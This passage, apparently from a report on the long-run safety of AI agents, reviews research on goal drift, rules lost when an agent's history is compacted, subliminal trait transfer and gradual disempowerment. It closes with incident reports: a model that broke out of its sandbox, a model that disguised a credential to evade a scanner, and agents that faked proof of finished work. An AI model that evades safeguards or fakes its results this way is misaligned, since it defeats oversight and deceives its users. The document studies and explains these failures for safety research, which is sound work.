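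Trusting later agents too easily causes a different failure, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose somebody has to test the backups eventually. The server agent may leave the job to its successor if it trusts the successor to do it. Every later agent can do the same, so nobody ever tests the backups. The paper adds that the results on trusting successors covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for an acceptable outcome rather than the best one.

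Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem, which concerns proofs, doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to sketch first results for agents that maximise expected utility. Its simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy (its response to every possible observation) in a single step. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without rewriting. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the two policies are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that chooses everything at once never has to trust a later self.

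Their second theorem covers an agent that makes one choice at a time. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a green or red button twice and can't remember the first press. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other press is red, it will press red. The theorem has to assume that no such trap exists, and Demski and colleagues call the resulting trust "bold and unjustifiable". They write that theorems of this kind are far from being practical advice. An agent that doesn't strictly prefer to remove a safeguard might still remove it out of indifference.

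More recent work on language models mostly aims for something weaker than a proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. It argues that a system would also need an accurate model of how it processes inputs, makes errors and responds to changes in itself.

The company can avoid much of this by not relying on the agent's opinion of its successor. The gate's invariant holds no matter which agent asks for a deletion, so it still holds after any number of handovers as long as no successor can alter the gate. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes something similar for self-modifying programs. Each modification would have to come with a proof, so people could establish properties of a system that keeps changing. Like the proof about the gate, these proofs would cover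 only what somebody has specified, and they would depend on assumptions about the environment, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out.

A chain of successors can also get worse without a change of goal. Suppose the server agent always picks the candidate successor that closes the most staff requests in a trial. Some candidates close requests without solving them, and if the trial doesn't detect this, each choice may favour candidates that do it slightly more. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) gives a formal result of this type, in which the true score falls because the agent improves itself according to an imperfect stand-in for its objective.

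### Preserving a goal by error correction

Even a small loss at each handover adds up. If a goal has a 99 percent chance of passing intact from one generation to the next, its chance of surviving 100 generations is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that digital systems could keep goals stable for very long periods. A computer can store a complicated set of values as data, compare several copies and repair any copy that has changed. Keeping the copies in different places protects them against a local disaster. They concluded that an institution built this way could be so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action would interrupt it.

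Suppose the company keeps three copies of the goal, each with an independent 1 percent chance of corruption per generation. After each generation a program takes a majority vote and restores all three copies to the winning version. The goal is lost only if at least two copies fail in the same generation, which has a probability of

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99)+(0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003.$$

With three copies, the chance of surviving 100 generations rises to 97 percent, and with five it rises to 99.9 percent. The repairs are essential, because if the three copies drifted separately for 100 generations with a vote only at the end, the chance that at least two were still intact would be 30 percent, lower than for a single copy.

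It is just as important that the copies are corrupted independently. Suppose one corruption in ten comes from a shared cause, such as a faulty update, that damages every copy at once. The chance of surviving 100 generations with three copies then falls from 97 percent to about 88 percent, and adding more copies cannot raise it above about 90 percent. For the server agent, many of the likely causes of corruption are shared, because the copies receive the same updates and an attacker who can change one can probably change the others.

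Error correction also works on data, and an agent's goal may not be a separate piece of data that can be protected on its own. In a language model the goal, so far as it has one, is part of the same weights that hold everything else. Copying the weights exactly preserves the old model, but a successor has different weights, and there may be nothing in them to compare with the original bit by bit. A commenter in *the control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that error-correcting codes at one level of a system don't guarantee what happens at another. The company could keep the first model frozen and use it to vet each new one, but then it would be relying on that model to judge a successor the model can't predict.

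If a system's goals can be preserved, bad goals will last as long as good ones. Suppose a company tells its agent never to delete the last copy of any customer record, and ten years later a new law gives customers the right to have their records erased. The more faithfully the agent's successors have preserved the original goal, the harder it will be to make them comply with the law. *Metagoals Endowing* (Goertzel, 2024) distinguishes goal stability, in which a system keeps its top-level goals as it changes, from "moderated goal evolution", in which it may alter them within limits. The second option would let the company correct the goal, but it requires a reliable way to tell a correction from drift.

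### Traits that pass through training data

Models already help build other models by producing their training data. In distillation, a common technique, developers train a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) reported that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from outputs that seem unrelated to them.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it answers "cat" much more often than it did before training. This suggests that a successor trained on the server agent's logs might pick up a bad habit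 with passwords from the agent, even if every mention of passwords were deleted from the logs.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, which slightly alters the numbers it produces. The easiest way for a student to imitate those numbers is to learn the same shift, which also changes how it answers questions about animals. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared. Preferences for four animals failed to transfer, and adding the shift for those animals directly to a model also had no effect. This account predicts little transfer between different models, because they represent the same concept in different directions.

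Researchers disagree about how much the effect matters in practice. Nief and colleagues regard it as a fragile by-product of LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and learning a small correction to them. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context, including the system prompt, which is the standing text at the start of a conversation. One student model trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training. Without a system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9 percent, close to the original model's 8.9 percent.

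Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer even when they trained all the weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. When teacher and student started from the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students preferred the target animal more strongly than any student in the matching control group did, and the median gain among those was 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, only 14 percent of students exceeded every control, with a median gain of 2.5 points, though that is still far more students than chance would explain. The models were small, most with 160 million to a billion parameters, and the researchers tried many training settings to see whether transfer was possible at all, so the results are weak evidence of how often it happens in commercial development.

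Building the successor from an unrelated model should therefore reduce the risk without removing it. Testing the old agent is a less dependable safeguard than it appears. Tang and colleagues found that teachers trained on first-person documents had a stronger preference than those trained on third-person documents, but passed on less of it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports that a student may also acquire a trait similar but not identical to the teacher's. A test for the original trait could miss the new one.

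Most of this evidence is about favourite animals, and a liking for owls is very different from a willingness to delete records. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that such experiments can't show whether the student acquires the preference or only the concept, because a teacher that loves owls may just make the student think of owls. The same paper identifies inherited traits by examining the change in a student's weights, without access to the training data. If that works for traits that matter, the company could use it to inspect a successor before handing over the servers. The experiments also cover only one step from teacher to student, so they don't show whether a trait would fade or grow over a hundred steps.

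### Harm to society without any violation

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if every handover goes well and no agent ever commits a serious violation. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought to function. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour. Even the worst regimes in history depended on their subjects, which gave those subjects some influence and eventually brought down governments that failed to meet basic needs.

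If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, that dependence weakens. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. Wages shrink as a share of income, so consumers have less power to determine what the economy produces. A state that relies on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes these changes harder to reverse. People might remain comfortable while their influence declines, or AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this process.

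None of this would violate a long-horizon safety guarantee, because the owners authorise every step. Ten thousand companies might each replace their technicians with a server agent for good commercial reasons, and all their guarantees could hold for decades, even with a stricter δ.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks events are unlikely to unfold this way. He objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and treats technology as a force acting on a passive society. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. A widespread belief that AI is about to take over could provoke a reaction long before any takeover, much as a rumour that a sound bank is failing can cause a run that destroys it. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that pressure in one part of society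 weakens resistance in another. That explains why resistance might fail, but Jedlička is right that it doesn't show that it would. He still expects that serious social conflict may accompany the spread of AI. Resistance is also likely to work better while employers and governments still need people.

It is also hard to tell when disempowerment has occurred. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people can depend on AI without being disempowered, and that deciding whether they have been disempowered involves a value judgement about which kinds of influence matter. Disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) similarly notes that, for individuals, deferring to an AI system is not in itself a problem. It suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants, rather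 than against AI agents alone, and that such teams could win even if their work no longer reflects what their human members value. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and for detection methods that track the same systems over time.

The company could at least measure its dependence on the server agent by switching the agent off for a week each year and checking whether staff can still run the servers. If they can in the first year but not in the tenth, the company has lost the ability to run its servers without the agent, and a count of violations would not have shown this.

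## Controlled experiments with agents on long runs

Controlled experiments test whether real agents go wrong over long runs in the ways theory suggests they might. Researchers give the same agent the same job under two conditions that differ in one respect, such as the length of its history, and compare the results. They usually measure the length of a run in tokens, the short words or parts of longer words that a language model reads and writes.

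### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal or constraints its owner gave it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested for it in a simulated investment firm. The agent managed the firm's portfolio under a system prompt with one of two goals, either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock suited only one of these goals. The agent then received news articles and emails from stakeholders that favoured the other goal but didn't order it to change. If an agent put 80 percent of its budget into suitable stocks without this pressure and 60 percent with it, its drift score would be 0.2.

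The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs per condition. Drift depended heavily on the wording of the system prompt. When the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, drift scores after 30 steps ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest. Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers added a few sentences telling the agent that profit was its only goal and that it should ignore emissions completely.

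In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit for a while so that it could cut emissions later, and then switch back. The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in what it bought in any of 240 runs. If those runs were all alike, the rule of three would put an upper bound of 1.25 percent on its chance of such drift per run. But it sometimes failed to sell all the stocks it had bought in the profit phase. The other models were also worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones. Similarly, the server agent might stop using a temporary permission when a job ends but never give it up.

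Arike and colleagues also tested whether the agent loses track of its goal because the system prompt is so far back in its history. They replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. This kept the system prompt just as far back, but most drift scores were much lower. They then restored the messages the agent had received and replaced its replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these meaningless replies, which suggests that a model tends to continue whatever pattern its past replies set. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive. The experiment's main weakness is its simplicity, since few real agents face a choice between two opposite goals under such blatant pressure.

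Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under the original pressure, all the newer models kept to their goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. But each model had only ten runs, and ten runs without a failure are compatible with a failure probability of up to 26 percent.

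The researchers then gave each model the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let it continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted, although they had resisted the pressure when they started afresh. Models that reason before they act generally did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In the goal-switching test, several models given a similar history put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

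A model's own history can have the same effect. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal and kept pursuing profit.

All the drifting histories in the main handover test came from a single run of GPT-4o mini, so the results may depend on peculiarities of that run. The effect was also much weaker in a second setting, a hospital emergency room, with only five runs per condition. Agents there had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, under pressure to rank patients by how sick they were instead. Drifting therefore meant putting the sickest patients first, so the emergency room results are weak evidence about whether models drift towards harm.

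In a guarantee, the system *S* has to include the agent's history. If the company gives the server agent a new model in June, testing that model with empty notes leaves out the notes it will inherit. The company could test the new model on a copy of the real notes, but that would cover only the notes as they stood in June.

### Lost constraints

An agent may also keep its goal but lose a rule that limits how it can pursue that goal. A language model can take in only so much text at once, so when an agent's history grows too long, the harness summarises or discards the older parts, a process called context compaction. A summary may record the state of the work well but omit a rule given on the first day.

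Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine tasks, each with a rule such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After a series of harmless jobs, the agent received a request that would break the rule. When the rule was still in the agent's history, no model carried out the request. After the history was compacted once, with no attacker involved, the models broke the rule in 57 of 189 attempts, or 30 percent. The rate was 59 percent for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for GLM-5.1. In a larger set of runs with five of the models, compaction raised the rate by 37 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 31 to 43.

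Compaction raised violations by 50 points for arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit of $100, but by only 6 points for rules against things that models often refuse to do anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. A safety test that covers only rules of the second kind would miss most of this effect.

Two further comparisons suggest that the summaries caused the rule-breaking. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60 percent of attempts when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and in none when he put the rule back into the same summary. He also had some models act on summaries written by other models. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 percent of attempts with its own summaries and in 53 percent with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's rate fell from 93 percent with its own summaries to 13 percent with GLM's. Each of these figures comes from only 15 attempts, but the differences are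 large. A company would therefore learn little about this risk by testing a model without the harness the model will run in.

The experiment's main weakness is that it was designed to provoke the failure. The summaries were unusually short, and every attempt ended with a request for something forbidden. The 30 percent is a rate per forbidden request, so an agent that never receives one would not break the rule this way. On the other hand, each agent in the main experiment went through only one compaction. In a separate test, violations rose from zero to 78 percent over four rounds. If each of the server agent's 20,000 jobs takes 5,000 tokens, it will use 100 million tokens in a year, which would mean 5,000 compactions if it compacts every 20,000 tokens.

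This also makes a clean record weaker evidence of future safety. An agent might refuse every forbidden request for three months, then comply with the next one because the last compaction removed the rule. Its hazard rate would have risen suddenly at that compaction, even though the model and the requests had not changed.

When a rule can be written down, the remedy is simple. The harness keeps the rule outside the part of the history that it compacts and reinserts it after each compaction. In Chen's main experiment, this brought violations back to zero and added about 47 tokens. Rules also did not decay when they were in a system message that the harness preserved.

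A rule can also lose its effect while it is still in the agent's history. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. The agent follows this rule at first. Many harmless exchanges later, the user asks it to continue with the inbox but doesn't repeat the rule, and the agent starts deleting emails without asking.

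They built 103 such scenarios, covering tasks such as email, finance and file management, and ran each one five times under four conditions. The history was either short or long, and the user either repeated the rule on returning to the task or did not. GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 12.4 percent of runs with a long history and no reminder, and in 1 percent of runs under each of the other three conditions. The paper's headline figure of 11.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval 6.4 to 17.1) counts only cases in which the model completed the matching task safely when reminded. The other six models ranged from 6.8 to 27.8 percent.

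No one in these scenarios was trying to make the agent fail. If the server agent failed at the same rate and the rule protected the only copy of the customer records, one such task would carry more than the 5 percent risk that the company was willing to accept for the whole year.

The "long" histories contained only about 6,000 tokens, little more than one job for the server agent, so the experiment can't show how the failure rate changes over months. Its results are also hard to reconcile with Chen's, in which models with the full rule in view never broke it. The difference may be due to the requests. Chen's agents were asked directly for something forbidden, which might have reminded them of the rule, while the agents in the second experiment were asked for something legitimate and had to remember an extra step to do it safely. If this explanation is right, ordinary requests are more dangerous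 than direct requests for something forbidden.

Shen and colleagues also tested a defence. One component looks up old rules that apply to the current task and repeats them to the agent. A second checks each proposed action against those rules before it takes effect, much as the gate checks deletions. With both in place, GPT-5.5 completed no task unsafely in 515 runs and completed 94 percent of tasks safely, up from 76.3 percent. If all 515 runs are independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6 percent on the rate of unsafe completion. If the five runs of each scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to that from 103 independent runs, and the bound is about 2.9 percent. The defence relies on a language model to find the right rules, so it is weaker than a gate whose rule never changes.

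### Loss of coherence

An agent's behaviour can also stop making sense, even if the agent hasn't adopted a different goal or forgotten a particular rule. Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested for this with Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Menon and colleagues summarise the result as showing that even capable models can fail catastrophically in runs of more than 20 million tokens. Some runs of the same model went well while others failed, and Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the failures and the point at which the model's context filled up. A larger context window would therefore not necessarily make a model more dependable, and an owner could not predict a failure from how full the context was.

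A successor, Vending-Bench 2, extends the business to a simulated year and scores the agent on its final bank balance. It is one of the few tests that cover a period as long as the server agent's, at least in simulated time. But the balance measures capability rather than safety, since an agent could make a fortune by cheating its suppliers or go bankrupt through confusion without harming anyone.

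*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) asks whether a model's failures come from consistent pursuit of the wrong goal or from incoherence. It borrows a standard method from statistics. Suppose a model answers the same numerical question many times. Its average squared error is then

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},$$

where the bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and the variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. The incoherence of the errors is the share that comes from variance.

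For example, suppose a disk will be full in 10 days. One model always predicts 13 days, so its bias is 3, its variance is zero and its squared error is 9. Another predicts 7 days half the time and 13 days the other half. Its average answer is correct, so its bias is zero, but its variance is 9. The models have the same average squared error, but the first has an incoherence of zero and the second has an incoherence of one. In the experiments, the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more of their error came from variance.

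The distinction matters for a guarantee because the two kinds of failure need different remedies. Suppose that in 5 percent of situations every copy of the server agent would delete the customer records, and in all other situations none would. Testing one copy in each kind of situation would find the problem, but a majority vote among three copies would not help, because all three would vote to delete. Suppose instead that each copy has an independent 5 percent chance of deleting the records in every situation. A single test would usually miss the problem, but a majority vote among three copies would reduce the risk to about 0.7 percent, just as voting protected the stored copies of a goal.

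An agent that cannot keep to a plan is unlikely to carry out a long deception, so incoherent failures are also less worrying in that respect. Such an agent could still delete the company's customer records, because that takes only one command.

The method is also limited on long runs because it measures how much separate attempts differ from each other. Two copies of an agent could inherit the same misleading note and make the same mistake for months, and their errors would look coherent even though neither had a wrong goal.

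### Agents that learn from experience

Some agents store what they learn from each task and consult it later, as the server agent does with its notes. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether this makes agents less safe. The agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks, such as using websites or doing simulated household chores, and their underlying models did not change. The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests and measured how often they complied, called the attack success rate.

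In Zhao and colleagues' longest experiment, an agent based on Qwen3-32B worked through more than 800 steps of harmless web tasks. Its attack success rate rose from about 52 percent to just over 55 percent. They attribute the rise to gradual, compounding degradation, not chance.

The numbers do not support so strong a claim. The test had 657 cases, so a rise of three percentage points is a net change of about 20 cases. If the first and last tests had used separate random samples of cases, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference would be about 5.4 points. The researchers used the same cases each time, which makes the comparison more precise, but the model's answers were partly random. By the usual test for paired results, a net change of 20 would be statistically significant only if no more than about 104 cases had changed in total (for example, if 62 became unsafe and 42 became safe).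 The paper does not report how many cases changed, and it describes only one run of one model. The rate never returned to its starting level, but all the later results are compared with the same first measurement, which may have been low by chance.

There is much better evidence for a smaller claim, that consulting memories of harmless work makes agents more willing to carry out harmful requests. When the researchers gave seven models a fixed set of memories, the attack success rate rose for every model on all three tests they used. They also checked whether longer prompts were the cause, by replacing the memories with extra instructions of the same length. These are the attack success rates, in percent, on a test of 100 harmful browser tasks:

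| Model | Before gathering experience | With memories | Longer instructions, no memories |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The longer instructions had little effect, so the content of the memories seems to be responsible. The memories were mostly about how to get things done, with many examples of completing a task and none of refusing one. Models that consulted more memories at once were less safe.

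This looks more like an early drop than a steady decline. In the simulated household, the attack success rate rose sharply at first and then levelled off. Qwen3-32B's rate on the 657-case test also rose from 51.8 to 54.2 percent with a fixed set of memories, nearly as much as it rose over the 800 steps. This would make sense if the agents consulted only three memories at a time, as they did in the main experiments, because storing more memories would not necessarily increase their influence on any one decision.

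A sudden early drop in safety is easier to deal with than a steady decline, because a tester can let the agent gather some experience before measuring it. But the kinds of memories the server agent has would also change. By October it might have thousands of examples of quickly granting requests from staff. In the experiments, adding examples of refusals made the agents safer, but it also made them fail harmless tasks more often.

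### Groups of agents and early warning

If an agent's early behaviour predicted its later behaviour, a company could watch it closely for a week and then decide whether to leave it alone for the rest of the year. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) suggest that this may be possible. They ran five separate populations of ten agents, each in a simulated town for 15 days. The town had jobs, money, a constitution and a town hall where the agents could vote on new laws. Its rules banned theft, violence and arson. Four of the populations each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four models.

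All ten agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived and committed no crimes. The Grok 4.1 Fast agents were violent from early on, and all were dead within four days. The Gemini 3 Flash agents all survived, but their crimes accumulated steadily until the end. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes but failed to keep themselves supplied with energy, and all died. Three agents survived in the mixed town, where crime rose quickly and then levelled off.

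Akkil and colleagues report that the towns differed visibly within the first week, and conclude that predicting long-term outcomes from early behaviour looks feasible. But they did not test any predictions. That would have required choosing a forecasting rule using some runs and trying it on others, and they report only one representative run of each town. The Grok town had already reached its final outcome by the end of the first week. Crime rose early in both the Gemini and mixed towns but kept rising in only one, so a rule that extended the early trend would have been wrong about the other.

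Even a successful forecast of this kind might not help the server agent's owner, because it relies on early crimes in the town, and the owner needs a warning before the first serious violation. The agent could suddenly delete the customer records without making smaller deletions first. The forecast also depends on which behavior the observer counts. The Claude agents committed no crimes, but the researchers confirmed 18 cases in which these agents lied about money, typically by telling others that they had run out of credits and would shut down without help.

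The mixed town raises another problem for testing, because it suggests that an agent's safety depends partly on the other agents around it. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 percent of their actions in a town of only Grok agents, but in 0.4 percent in the mixed town, although the comparison rests on three Grok agents in one run. The evidence that other agents can make an agent less safe is weaker still. Claude agents went from no violations to three in 8,168 actions, which is too few to show that the other agents were the cause. If this dependence is real, a guarantee for the server agent would have to list the agents it deals with among its conditions *C*, and the guarantee would lapse when a supplier replaced its own agent.

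### Simulated time and simulated stakes

A run that is long in tokens may cover only a short period of deployment. At 5,000 tokens per job, the server agent would use 100,000 tokens, the length of the longest goal-drift runs, in about nine hours. The 20 million tokens of a Vending-Bench run would take it about 73 days. These conversions count only tokens, so they leave out changes that happen as time passes, such as staff leaving, passwords expiring or software going out of date. The 15 days in *Emergence World* may be an exception, but the paper calls them real time in one place and simulated time in another.

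The experiments also had no real consequences, since Chen's harness recorded the agents' commands without carrying them out and the investment firm had no investors. A model that recognises this might behave better than it would in real use, or it might take risks because nobody can get hurt, so it is uncertain whether the results overstate or understate the danger. Menon and colleagues noticed signs in some transcripts that the models had recognised the test, and suggest that this could have made them more likely to follow the latest instruction.

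The models also change faster than researchers can study them. Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare future models because the best model they had already did too well on it. Within about a year, newer models resisted the same pressure almost perfectly and failed only on a different test, so a failure rate measured on one model is a poor estimate for its successor. None of these experiments had enough independent runs to support the company's 95 percent guarantee, even for the models tested.

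The experiments' findings about causes will probably stay valid longer than the failure rates they measured. If a summary omits a rule and nothing else records it, no future model can know the rule exists, however capable it is. The company can easily check its own system for this by giving the server agent a harmless rule, letting the harness compact the history several times, and then asking the agent to do something the rule forbids.

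## Observations of agents at work and reports of incidents

An experiment can test only for failures that somebody has thought of. Agents doing real work also fail in ways nobody expected, and the organisations that run them sometimes publish what happened. These reports can show that a kind of failure is possible, and often what led to it, but estimating how common it is from them is much harder.

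### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored internal use of the model and saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

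Many of these failures came from persistence. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which an agent runs, but the new model often kept trying. In one case, it found a real improvement while working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it instead followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox should have prevented this, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in it and made the submission. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

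A model can become more dangerous by being more persistent, without becoming more skilful or changing its goal. If each attempt to escape a sandbox has an independent 1 percent chance of success, a model that stops after five attempts escapes in about 5 percent of runs, while one that makes 300 attempts escapes in about 95 percent. A tester who stopped every run after ten minutes might never see the second model succeed.

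OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. No one seems to have been harmed, so the violation was not serious. If the model had published the server agent's customer records instead, closing the submission would have been just as ineffective.

In a second case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A security scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model's first attempt, so the model disguised the credential. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve.

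The server agent could do the same by accident. Suppose it is allowed to copy customer records to a folder for testing, and also to share that folder with a supplier. Each action is within its authority, but together they give the records to an outsider. A check on single actions can prevent this only if it keeps track of what is in the folder. Checking one action at a time is enough for the gate that protects the last copy of the records, because it checks what would remain after each deletion.

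After these and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures, built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause a session and alert the user, and made it easier for users to see what the model was doing. OpenAI had found that its models were worse at retaining instructions in long runs, and it reports that training the model to retain them kept it aligned for longer. This fits the experiments in which agents broke rules that had dropped out of their history or that nobody had repeated. But OpenAI does not say how large the improvement was, or how long a run can last before the trained model starts to lose instructions.

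OpenAI tested the new safeguards by running the model again in recreations of a small set of the situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before taking effect. The same command could have done serious damage on a server running the company's database, so the low rating seems partly due to luck.

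The replay is also an easy test, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with these failures in mind. It does not test how well they would catch a new kind of failure. The recreated situations were imperfect and the model's behaviour is partly random, so the model did not always attempt the same thing again.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks. It gives no number of runs, hours or misaligned actions, so outsiders cannot use this report to calculate a bound on the risk. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that the repairs to its own product worked. Its account of the failures is more credible, because it chose to publish them even though they are embarrassing.

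### METR's collection of incidents

METR gathered and compared incidents from several developers for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In each incident, an agent clearly and knowingly acted against its user's intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 of them.

Eighteen of the incidents came from METR's own capability tests. METR had found more than 100 solutions in these tests that it considered cheating, and kept those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents, which METR searched with the help of a language model. Companies taking part in the assessment supplied the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

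The total therefore depends heavily on what companies publish. Anthropic's system cards, the documents it releases with new models, supplied 21 of the 24 public cases, and an OpenAI article supplied the other three. This does not mean that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. Thirteen of the cases involve Claude Mythos Preview and one involves the older Claude Opus 4.6, but the newer model may have had a more detailed system card.

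Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* gives examples from the collection. One agent made a fake screenshot of a web application and presented it as proof that the work was finished. Another accidentally saw the correct answer to a question, then widened the margin of error on its estimate so the result would not look suspiciously precise.

METR found both overreach and deception in 25 of the 44 incidents. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. But an incident in which the agent had erased the evidence would have been much less likely to enter the collection, and METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld far more severe ones.

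Cheating was common on long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* says the Frontier Risk Report found that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the runs that had been scored as successes. At that rate, a model with an apparent success rate of 50 percent would have an honest success rate of at most 42 percent. Cheating also made the 50% time horizon almost meaningless for OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

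Cheating on a test is rarely a serious violation, but it matters for a guarantee of long-term safety because the agent puts the result ahead of its user's intentions. METR writes in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them or appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

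This is some evidence for Thorstad's view that a system can pursue its goals without trying to take control of everything around it. It is weaker evidence about agents on much longer runs. The agent that copied the administrator's password had no reason to copy it until the run was long enough to make the effort worthwhile, and most of the agents in METR's incidents had a single task to finish.

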